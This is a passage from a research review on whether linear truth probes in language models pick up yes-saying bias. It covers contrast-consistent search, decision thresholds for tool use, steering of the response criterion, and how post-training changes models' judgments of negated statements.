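The correction needs no truth labels, only pairs of prompts that contain the same material but different instructions. Subtracting one prompt's activations from the other's leaves only what the instruction changed. A few directions, typically eight, account for most of these differences, and the correction removes the probe's components along them.

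The original probe had evidently learned something about the model's upcoming reply as well as about correctness. Its performance barely changed when the letters A and B replaced the words, in either order, and dropped only a little when 0 meant correct, so the tokens themselves were not the main problem. Performance dropped sharply when "no" or "false" expressed a favourable judgement, or when the question asked about incorrectness. These sharp drops occurred mainly where the model followed the reversed instruction, as one would expect if the probe partly tracks the reply.

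For two other tasks, judging whether one statement follows from another and whether a reply is safe, reversing the question lowered the probe's AUROC to 0.504 and 0.480. When an accurate model answers a reversed question, r is the opposite of τ in the formula for activations. The truth and answer parts then oppose each other, which gives an AUROC near 0.5 when they are about equally strong. The correction restored the scores to 0.827 and 0.891.

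These results support the first three conditions well. They do not test the fourth, because the prompts changed how an accurate model should express its judgement but not how readily it accepts a statement.

### Reading activations close to the answer

A language model prepares its next word at the last token of the prompt, in the last layers, and both studies of changed instructions found the problem there. In one of Jayabahu's Gemma runs, the ally-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.354 on rival trials at layer 26 and 0.008 at layer 27, out of 42 layers. At some earlier layers, the same kind of probe ranked rival trials perfectly. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* also reports that the judgement is readable at intermediate layers, before the form of the reply begins to interfere.

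Marks and Tegmark's probes should be less exposed to acquiescence bias, because they read activations at the end of a statement with no question attached. The model is not due to produce an answer word at that point, so a preference for one answer word should not affect the probes. They might still pick up a general tendency to accept statements as true, which a model could in principle represent as soon as the statement ends.

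When a probe reads the last token of a judgement prompt, truth and approval are hard to tell apart. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) recorded activations at that token while Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." The direction along which these activations varied most correlated at 0.89 with the model's choices. Lu, Song and Wang then had the model judge statements about the alphabet, such as whether "a" comes before "b", and found the direction of greatest variation for those too. The statements' scores along the two directions correlated at 0.995.

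That figure compares scores, not directions. True and false statements about the alphabet form two well-separated groups, so any two directions that separate the groups will give scores with a correlation close to 1, even if the directions are far apart. Moving activations along the shared direction changed yes/no answers to factual questions, which is better evidence that the model uses it. In smaller models, the direction also matched the model's own answers better than it matched the truth, so Lu and colleagues interpret it as assent. The model could still be assenting to statements it rates as credible, which is what one would want from its judgement.

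A probe that reads the last token does not always follow the model's answer. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, gave models premises that contradict common sense, such as that smoking prevents lung cancer, and asked yes/no questions about what follows. They trained probes only on questions where the premises agreed with common sense. On 80 questions where the premises contradicted it, the probes recovered the answer supported by the premises at least 97% of the time in eight models. The models' written answers were right 35% to 53% of the time.

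The models' written answers were right about half the time. This doesn't fit Ding and Zhang's explanation that the answers revert to common sense, because a model that consistently gave the common-sense answer would be wrong nearly every time. "Yes" was the correct answer to 47.5% of the questions, so a model that always said "yes" would score 47.5% and one that always said "no" would score 52.5%. One of the eight models scored exactly 47.5%. A strong tendency to say "yes" or to say "no" could therefore explain much of the poor performance. If so, the probes were unaffected by a large bias present at the token they were reading, as the threshold argument predicts for a bias that is the same on every question. Separate counts of "yes" and "no" answers would show whether the models had such a bias.

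### Removing the answer word without labels

Contrast-consistent search is meant to avoid this problem by using neither truth labels nor the model's answers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One version in each pair is true. The two versions differ in both truth and their last word, and the last word is likely to have a large effect on the activations.

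Burns and colleagues remove the effect of the words "Yes" and "No" by subtracting the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and the average of all the "No" versions from each "No" version. Let τ be +1 when the right answer is "yes" and −1 when it is "no". The activations are μ + τt + v₁ for the "Yes" version and μ − τt + v₂ for the "No" version, where μ is common to both versions, t is the truth direction, and v₁ and v₂ are the effects of the words. If half the right answers are "yes", the two averages are μ + v₁ and μ + v₂, and subtracting them leaves τt and −τt. The subtraction also removes any constant extra approval of "Yes".

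The method then looks for a probe that turns these activations into probabilities p₊ and p₋ that the two versions are true. It minimises, on average over the questions,

(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. The second is small when at least one of them is near zero, which penalizes answering 0.5 to everything. With p₊ = 0.9 and p₋ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas 0.5 for both gives 0.25. A perfectly consistent and confident probe has zero loss, but so does the same probe with its answers reversed, so the loss does not determine which end means "true". Burns and colleagues chose whichever end gave the higher accuracy.

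Averaged over five models and ten datasets, contrast-consistent search was 71.2% accurate, compared with 62.8% for the models' ordinary answers and 83.7% for logistic regression trained on truth labels. Moving the threshold on the ordinary answers so that half received each label raised their accuracy to 67.2%. About half of the method's advantage over the ordinary answers could therefore come from correcting a bias toward one label rather than finding a better direction.

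Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero loss without finding the truth. It can track any yes/no property of the questions, such as whether they mention an animal, by giving p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 when the property is present and the reverse when it is absent. The probabilities then always add up to one and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero. Whether the model would say yes to a question is such a property, so a probe that copies the model's answers has the same loss as one that finds the truth.

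A probe that always answers "yes" has zero loss, since it gives p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 for every question. Subtracting the average separately from the "Yes" and "No" versions prevents a linear probe from learning this, because both versions then have the same average score. But this removes only the average pull toward "Yes", so if a model's pull is stronger for some questions than for others, those differences remain.

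The experiments show that the ambiguity matters in practice, at least when another feature is prominent. Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the resulting classifiers did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, but many separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. When the prompt included a character called Alice who "thinks it is positive" or "thinks it is negative", the classifiers predicted Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive. Logistic regression trained on truth labels worked well in all the experiments.

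Farquhar and colleagues point out that the classifier may only detect whether the label at the end of the prompt repeats the word Alice used, rather than represent her opinion. Either way, the example is closer to sycophancy than to acquiescence, because Alice's opinion changes from prompt to prompt. A planted opinion is also much more conspicuous than a mild lean toward "yes".

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) offers a partial remedy, which is to group similar activations and then normalise within each group. This usually improved accuracy on prompts with a planted bias. The standard method also did better on biased prompts in these experiments than Farquhar and colleagues had reported, so how badly it fails seems to depend on the model and layer.

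### An experiment that would decide the question

No published experiment appears to measure a model's acquiescence and then check whether a truth direction contains it. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* comes closest, but it compares probe scores with the correct answers, not with the model's surplus of "yes" answers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* does not analyse the models' answers. Lu compares probes with models' answers but cannot distinguish a mistaken model from an acquiescent one.

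A decisive experiment would first have to break the aliasing. The table shows how to do this for a true statement that the model judges correctly. For a false statement, every sign reverses.

| Question | Answer code | Truth | Affirmative answer | Letter A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it true? | A = yes, B = no | + | + | + |
| Is it true? | A = no, B = yes | + | + | − |
| Is it false? | A = yes, B = no | + | − | − |
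| Is it false? | A = no, B = yes | + | − | + |

An ordinary training set contains only the first row, where all three labels agree. Across all four rows, the labels are uncorrelated if there are equal numbers of true and false statements. The researcher would also alternate which option comes first, as in Huang's design.

The sets of comparisons suggested for the factor model, such as those of composers' birth dates, would suit this experiment. Their negated versions also keep the probe from learning the polarity-sensitive direction t_P. The researcher could train the probe on 120 of the 240 sets and test it on the other 120, drawn from different subjects. The model has to be open-weight so that the researcher can record its activations, and the comparisons have to be hard enough that the model makes mistakes.

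The researcher would train one probe on prompts from the first row only and another on the same number of examples from all four rows, then check whether each probe's score predicts the model's answer among statements with the same truth value. If it does not, the probe has not absorbed the answer. A score that does predict the answer is ambiguous, because a false statement that the model represents as true should get both a high score and the answer "true".

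Pairs of opposite statements separate belief from a tendency to say yes, as they do in a questionnaire. Suppose the threshold is zero and a probe gives +0.9 to "Schubert was born before Donizetti" and −0.1 to the reverse. Half the difference, 0.5, measures how strongly the model favours Schubert as the earlier-born. Half the sum, 0.4, measures how strongly the probe favours accepting both statements, which no belief about the dates can justify. Averaging the model's answers over the four rows and both printed orders gives a corresponding surplus of "true" answers for each pair.

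If half the sum of the scores predicts the surplus in the answers from pair to pair, the probe has picked up a tendency to accept statements. With 120 test sets, a correlation of about 0.2 would be distinguishable from chance. If the correlation appears only for the probe trained on the first row, the cause is aliasing, and a more varied training set will remove it. If it appears for both probes, the tendency lies partly along the direction that best separates true from false, and balanced training will not remove it.

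A positive result would be easier to explain if the researcher compared activations at different points in the prompt. If the question and answer code come after the statement, they cannot affect the activations at the statement's full stop, because the model processes text from left to right. A correlation at the full stop therefore could not come from the model preparing to say a particular word. If the correlation appeared only at the last token of the prompt, that would suggest it comes from the model preparing its reply.

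A tendency to say yes that was equally strong on every pair would produce no correlation. To detect it, a researcher would have to change how readily the model answers "true", for example by instruction, and check whether a fixed probe's scores change with the answers.

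## Separating what a model represents from where it sets its threshold

A model can answer "yes" to every question even when its internal representations contain good evidence about which answers should be "no". Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found an extreme example in Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. They asked it 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half the conclusions did, and the rest differed from a valid conclusion by one change of meaning, usually between an affirmative and a negative claim. The model always said "yes", so exactly half its answers were right.

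The model's probabilities were much more informative than its answers. The log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no" was usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, with an AUROC of 0.887. But this margin was always above zero, favoring "yes", and its distribution was centered 4.6 standard deviations above zero. When Villuri and colleagues replaced the zero threshold with one fitted on other logical structures, accuracy rose to 81%. That is about the best a new threshold could do. If the margins for valid and invalid conclusions are normally distributed with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.887 corresponds to a d' of 1.71, for which the best threshold gives 80% accuracy. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect, bringing the average margin close to zero and accuracy to 82%.

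The model also usually answered "yes" when asked whether the conclusion did *not* follow, so a tendency to judge every conclusion valid can't alone explain its answers. Reversing the order of the options changed none of them. The model may have been biased towards the word "yes" or towards the affirmative verdict, and these checks can't distinguish the two.

The threshold in this experiment is on the model's own scale of log-probabilities, so it can't show whether one model needs more evidence than another. That comparison requires an evidence scale shared by all models.

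### A common scale of evidence

Dong and colleagues built such a scale from questions about tools. One question describes a very dry room and asks whether using a humidifier is a wise choice. The room's state v is 0 when normal, −2 when very dry and +3 when dangerously wet, and the tool changes it by an amount e. The evidence for "yes" is how much closer to normal the tool brings the room:

ΔU = |v| − |v + e|

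A humidifier adds 2, so in the very dry room the score is 2 − 0 = +2 and the answer is "yes". In the dangerously wet room, the score is 3 − 5 = −2 and the answer is "no". Language models rated what each tool does, and a fixed rule computed the scores and answers. The answer is "yes" for half of the 1,880 questions. Many tools appear both in a state they improve and in one they worsen, so recognising the tool is not enough to answer correctly.

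For each model, they fitted the curve

P("yes") = σ(a(ΔU − τ))

The slope a measures sensitivity. The criterion is measured by τ, the score at which the curve crosses 50%. With a slope of 0.5 and a τ of 2, a model answers "yes" 50% of the time at a score of +2 and 12% of the time at −2. With the same slope and a τ of 0, the rates are 73% and 27%.

The study covered 44 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. With reasoning switched off, 21 had a well-determined criterion, and it was positive for 18 of those, meaning they said "yes" too rarely. Sensitivity generally rose with size within a family, but size did not determine the criterion, which was +2.18 for one release of Mistral-Small-24B and −1.10 for a later one.

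The sign of τ is more reliable than its value. The models responded to whether an action helped or harmed, but hardly to how much. The median model said "yes" to between 13% and 17% of harmful actions and to between 43% and 52% of helpful ones, with no steady rise as the score increased. In nine of the 21 models, the rate of "yes" never reached 50%, so the crossing point comes from the fitted curve rather than from the data.

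The two measures are also not fully independent. Dong and colleagues found that τ is almost exactly a linear function of c divided by d'. By their conversion, a model with a c of 0.5 has a τ of about 1.5 if its d' is 1, and about 0.7 if its d' is 2. A model's τ can therefore move toward zero just because the model gets better at telling the cases apart. This problem doesn't affect the count of conservative models, because the same models are conservative by the ordinary criterion c.

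It is harder to tell whether the models are too cautious or disagree with the rule. With reasoning off, Qwen3.5-27B said "no" to using a rivet gun on a very loose joint. The rule counts that answer as a mistake, but someone who would try tightening the joint first might also say "no". No people answered the questions, so the models' thresholds can't be compared with human ones.

### A high threshold or a preference for "no"

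A model can say "yes" too rarely because it is reluctant to recommend an action or because it favours the answer "no". To separate these causes, Dong and colleagues gave 16 of the models three reversed wordings, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "no" supports the action. They then recoded the answers so that a positive criterion always meant too little support for acting.

A reluctance to act raises the recoded criterion under both wordings. A preference for "no" raises it under the original wording and lowers it under the reversed one. If τ_d is the threshold for acting and b the preference for "no",

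τ(original) = τ_d + b

τ(reversed) = τ_d − b

As with balanced keying, half the sum of the two criteria is τ_d and half their difference is b.

| Model | Original criterion | Threshold for acting, τ_d | Preference for "no", b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | +3.57 | −0.42 | +3.99 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +3.37 | +0.32 | +3.04 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +3.07 | −0.17 | +3.24 |
| GLM-4-32B | +2.56 | −0.86 | +3.42 |
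| Qwen3-14B | +2.62 | +2.04 | +0.58 |
| gemma-2-27b | +2.50 | +2.80 | −0.30 |
| gemma-3-27b | +2.45 | +3.42 | −0.97 |
| phi-4 | +1.45 | +2.19 | −0.74 |

Values beyond 3 are outside the range of the evidence scores, so only their sign is reliable.

The first four models mostly said "no" under either wording, and their apparent caution disappears once b is removed. Seven others, including the last four in the table, stayed conservative under all three reversed wordings. Most of these seven readily said "yes" when asked whether an action was unwise or a mistake, so they were biased against acting rather than against "yes" in general, much like the models with an omission bias in moral dilemmas.

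Dong and colleagues classify all twelve models outside the first group as conservative, but the evidence for five of them is mixed. Two of these, Qwen3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, had no usable fit under any reversed wording.

A response style therefore explains the shortage of "yes" in only four of the 16 models, and in those it is a pull toward "no". Telling whether that pull is nay-saying or a preference for the word "no" would require Huang's method of replacing the words with letters.

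### How deciding to act differs from judging truth

The threshold for acting has no close equivalent in factual judgment. Requiring strong evidence before acting can be sensible, because doing nothing is usually an option and needless action has downsides. But either "Paris is in France" or "Paris is not in France" must be true, so there is no similar default. A model that applied a high threshold to both statements would sometimes reject both, which is inconsistent rather than just cautious.

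A model can also judge the facts correctly and still make a bad decision. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) sorts cases by whether a model answers every factual question about a situation correctly and whether it then makes the right decision. When a model gets the facts right but the decision wrong, ignorance of those facts can't explain the error.

A model's criterion (c) on the tool questions doesn't reliably predict its criterion for other decisions about when to act. Dong and colleagues compared the two in 18 models, using four other benchmarks. The correlation was close to zero on two benchmarks, +0.19 on a third, and +0.51 on the fourth, though that last correlation depended on three models. There is even less reason to expect the criterion from the tool questions to predict how a model judges facts.

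The closest link between the two tasks comes from Jev, the decision model that returns a probability instead of text. It judged the tool questions as statements, such as "Using the humidifier is a wise choice in this situation". Its τ was +1.35, and its b was indistinguishable from zero, as expected for a model that doesn't choose between answer words. But in the synthetic survey of Lithuanian employees, Jev agreed more than people did with both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, so its high threshold for endorsing the tool statements does not apply to statements in general.

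### Steering the criterion

If sensitivity and criterion are separate, researchers should be able to change one without changing the other. Dong and colleagues tried this by steering, or adding a fixed vector to a model's activations while it answers. They trained a probe to predict each model's own "yes" and "no" answers to the tool questions, then added the probe's direction to the activations about 60% of the way through the layers.

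Steering was tested on 600 requests, half of which needed an external tool. Mistral-Small-24B called the tool in 37% of cases without steering and 55% with it, and its threshold c moved from +0.39 to −0.13. In Qwen3-8B the rate rose only from 56% to 60%. Accuracy changed by at most four percentage points in the five models of the main test, because steering produced both more correct calls and more needless ones.

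Sensitivity stayed stable partly because the analysis included only steering strengths that kept d' within 25% of its original value. Eleven of the 16 models moved significantly toward acting, but only four passed all the further checks. These required the effect to be at least three times that of unrelated directions of the same length, and at least half of it to remain after removing directions linked to refusal, sycophancy and general engagement.

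Distillation gives stronger evidence, because it puts the change into the model's weights. The researchers trained four models to reproduce the answer probabilities of their own steered copies on half of the tool questions, then tested them on the other half without steering. The criterion moved toward "yes" in all four, though the shift in gemma-3-12b fell just short of significance. None had a significant change in slope.

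A change in slope can be real without being statistically significant. Mistral-Small-24B's slope fell from 0.59 to 0.42, and the data could not rule out a meaningful change in that model or in Qwen3-8B. The results on other benchmarks are more convincing. On five for which the researchers could rank cases by answer probability, every distilled model's AUROC stayed within 0.02 of its original value, even though the threshold c moved toward acting.

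The change in accuracy depended on where the threshold started, as expected when a threshold shifts. Accuracy rose by up to six points on benchmarks where a model had been too cautious. Where a model had already been too ready to act, accuracy mostly fell or barely changed, with a worst drop of about ten points. Training on the correct answers instead raised the slope in all four models and also brought τ close to zero. The criterion can therefore move almost alone, but no method in this experiment improved sensitivity without also moving the criterion.

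### What steering changes

A change in c doesn't show what has changed inside the model. Adding the same amount of evidence to every case has the same effect on the answers as lowering the threshold by that amount. A steered model could say "yes" more often because it favours the word, because it is readier to act, or because it now rates every action as wiser. The steering direction could combine all three, since a probe trained on a model's own answers also picks up whatever evidence those answers reflect.

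Reversed wordings help to distinguish a greater readiness to act from a stronger preference for "yes". Greater readiness to act should raise support for acting under both the original and reversed wordings, while a stronger preference for "yes" should raise it under the original and lower it under the reversed. In Qwen3-8B, distillation raised support for acting by 30 percentage points under the original wording and lowered it by 11 under the reversed ones. Half the sum of these two changes, about 9 points, is the shift common to both, and half the difference, about 20 points, is the shift that changes sign when the wording is reversed.

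| Distilled model | Slope, before and after | Criterion, before and after | Shared change | Change that flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47, 0.55 | +2.33, −2.11 | +9 points | +20 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75, 0.73 | +1.88, +0.86 | +2 | +5 |
| gemma-3-12b | 0.36, 0.35 | +2.17, +0.30 | −1 | +10 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.59, 0.42 | +3.47, +0.19 | +9 | +12 |

So most of the change was a preference for "yes", at least on these questions. In Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, steering also had an effect that did not depend on the answer word.

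Dong and colleagues looked for that second component on two benchmarks where "yes" was not a possible answer. For comparison, they trained copies of Qwen3-8B and gemma-3-12b to imitate a model they had changed only by raising its probability of "yes". The models distilled from steered copies moved further toward acting than these comparison models, but the differences in c were only 0.03 to 0.07. In Qwen3-8B, the comparison training alone produced half to three quarters of the shift. So teaching a model to say "yes" can make it more likely to act in formats that don't use the word.

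The direction also depends on the wording. For three of four models, the directions fitted under "wise" and "unwise" were almost perpendicular. If there were a single direction for "yes", or for acting, they should have been nearly parallel or nearly opposite. This is only weak evidence, because logistic regression can give quite different directions for similar activations.

Steering is therefore useful for changing how often a model says "yes" while largely preserving its ranking of the cases, but it does not isolate response style. It is also often unnecessary. On benchmarks with fixed answer words or letters, adding a constant to one answer's score worked as well as steering in 19 of 20 comparisons when the researchers chose both adjustments using fifty labelled examples.

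None of these experiments used factual statements, but the same comparison would work there with the questions "Is it true?" and "Is it false?".

### Biases that a threshold cannot explain

Telling a model how common each answer is should also move its criterion, without changing the model itself. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested this by having six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their post-trained versions, judge whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Laubrock scored each text by the log-probability of "AI" minus that of "human", and calculated d' from the AUROC of these scores so that d' did not depend on a threshold.

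Telling the models that 80% of the texts came from AI, instead of 20%, changed c by an average of 1.19 and d' by 0.14. Reversing the order of the two answers changed c by 0.78 and d' by 0.16. These manipulations mainly affected the criterion, although d' also changed reliably in 28 of 72 comparisons of stated shares.

Other instructions that should move a threshold may have little effect. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), open models were told the probability that an answer was right and a threshold for giving it. When the stated threshold rose by 0.40, the threshold that OLMo 3 and SmolLM3 models followed rose by only 0.07 to 0.31, and in Tulu 3 models it fell. Researchers who use instructions to change a model's readiness to say "true" should therefore check that it changed.

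On some texts, the models did worse than chance. The post-trained Gemma 3 12B had a d' of −0.81 on short chat messages, so it scored an AI message above a human one only about 28% of the time. A misleading cue can reverse the order of the scores like this, unlike a uniform bias toward either answer. A probe that Laubrock trained on newspaper texts also ranked the chat messages backwards, so features that mark AI writing in one kind of text may mark human writing in another.

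### Negated statements before and after post-training

Laubrock then tested factual judgment on 748 pairs of negated statements from Marks and Tegmark's collection, such as the true statement "The city of Bokaro is not in China". The models answered "True" or "False", with the two options presented in both orders. Separately, probes read the activations at the last token of the prompt, two thirds of the way through the layers. With this many statements, the method can give a d' of at most 4.54.

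| Model | Probe, base | Probe, post-trained | Answers, base | Answers, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 4.34 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.31 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The probes scored at or near the maximum throughout, but the answers of four base models scored far below it. Post-training greatly improved the answers of all four. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 did not have this gap, and post-training made OLMo 3's answers slightly worse. The Gemma results are less certain because the base models put only about a fifth to a quarter of the total probability on "True" and "False".

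The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus also answered "False" to nearly everything, with criteria of 2.6 and 3.0, so they had a strong bias as well as a poor ranking. Correcting the bias alone would have helped only OLMo 2. If the bell curves are equally wide, a neutral threshold gives OLMo 2 about 66% accuracy. Apertus ranked true statements below false ones, so the same threshold gives it about 33%, worse than the 50% it would get by always answering "False".

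OLMo 2 and Apertus, whose developers released intermediate versions, already showed the repair after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The training data for both included thousands of requests to judge statements true or false, but Laubrock did not remove these to test whether they caused the repair. A separate experiment on authorship gives more direct evidence that examples can change how a model answers. Adding about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to a small fine-tuning run of OLMo 2 raised d' on other newspaper texts to 2.18, compared with −0.06 when the labels were random. The results of probes at the text itself hardly changed.

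### Did the base models represent the truth?

The probes classified the negated statements perfectly while the base models answered poorly. This suggests, but doesn't quite establish, that the models represented the statements' truth and didn't use it in their answers. The probes were trained only on negated statements, which are true exactly when the city is not in the country. A probe could therefore score perfectly by detecting whether the city and country are associated and reversing the result, even if the model had not processed the "not".

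Another of Laubrock's results supports this possibility. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, probes trained on affirmative statements ranked negated statements backwards, with d' values of −1.28 and −1.43, respectively. After fine-tuning, the same kind of probe ranked them correctly, with values of +0.69 and +3.05. Fine-tuning had therefore changed the activations at the end of the prompt. Probes trained on negated statements could not show this change because their scores were already at the maximum.

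The reversal was incomplete, though. If the base models had represented only the association, the affirmative probe should have been wrong almost every time. The models may have represented both the association and, more weakly, truth, as in the two-direction model of Bürger and colleagues.

Laubrock also combined the lower layers of a base model with the upper layers of its fine-tuned version. In both OLMo 2 and Apertus, the answers stayed as good as the fine-tuned model's when the lowest 8 of the 32 layers came from the base model, but the improvement from fine-tuning disappeared when the lowest 16 did. The changes that mattered were therefore mainly in layers 9 to 16, well before the model produces an answer.

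Laubrock then copied activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model, one layer and one part of the prompt at a time. The prompt contained the question, then the statement, then the instruction to answer and the word "Answer:". The table shows what share of the improvement each copy transferred in OLMo 2.

| Layer in OLMo 2 | Activations at the statement | Activations after the statement |
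|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 36% |
| 12 | 82% | 37% |
| 14 | 67% | 52% |
| 16 | 33% | 97% |

Replacing only the base model's layer 12 activations at the statement with those from the fine-tuned OLMo 2 corrected most of its answers. The base model's upper layers could use the better representation, so much of the original problem lay in how the model represented the statement. The result was similar when the question came after the statement, so the fine-tuned model encoded negation better even before the question appeared.

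Apertus fits the idea of a faulty readout better. Copying activations at the statement never transferred more than 23% of the model's improvement, while copying those after the statement transferred 96% by layer 10. Activations after the statement already contain information from it, however, so copying shows where the improvement is present, not necessarily where the model computed it. In Gemma 3 4B and 12B, copying the statement's activations transferred at most 19% and 45%, respectively.

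### Three sources of a wrong answer

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three reasons a model's answers can be uninformative: the threshold is misplaced, the readout misses the evidence, or the evidence is absent. Each predicts a different combination of results.

| Source of the error | Ranking by answer probabilities | Ranking by a probe | Effect of a better threshold | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
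| Threshold | Good | Good | Large improvement | Qwen3-0.6B on logic |
| Readout | Near or below chance | Good | Little or none | Apertus base model on negated statements |
| Missing knowledge | Poor | Poor | Little or none | Qwen3-0.6B on long mazes |

In the maze task, the model had to judge where an ant would end up after a series of moves. On long paths, the AUROC was 0.54 for the answer probabilities and 0.58 for a probe, so there was little information for a new threshold or readout to recover. The limit was milder for Laubrock's affirmative statements about diverse facts, where the OLMo 2 base model had a d' of 1.79 in its answers and 2.15 in the probe. Post-training hardly changed either value.

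The first row matters most for acquiescence, because a uniform tendency to say "yes" is a threshold error. Such errors seem to be common in post-trained models. In Villuri and colleagues' logic task, the probe's AUROC exceeded that of the answer probabilities by only 0.076 for the smallest Qwen3 model and 0.008 for the 8-billion-parameter one. The large gaps that Laubrock found on negated statements were all in base models.

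The second row is the hardest to establish, since the Apertus base model belongs there only if its probe really detected truth.

A model that uses different thresholds for different subjects can also appear to have a poor readout. Suppose a model has a d' of 2 in each of two subjects, for an AUROC of 0.92. If a response style adds 1 to every score in the first subject and subtracts 1 from every score in the second, the AUROC within each subject stays at 0.92, but the pooled AUROC falls to about 0.84. A probe unaffected by the response style would then appear to separate true statements from false ones better than the model's answers do. Llama 3.1 8B leaned in opposite directions on two of Braun's legal tasks, so this could realistically happen. Calculating the AUROC separately for each subject would reveal it.
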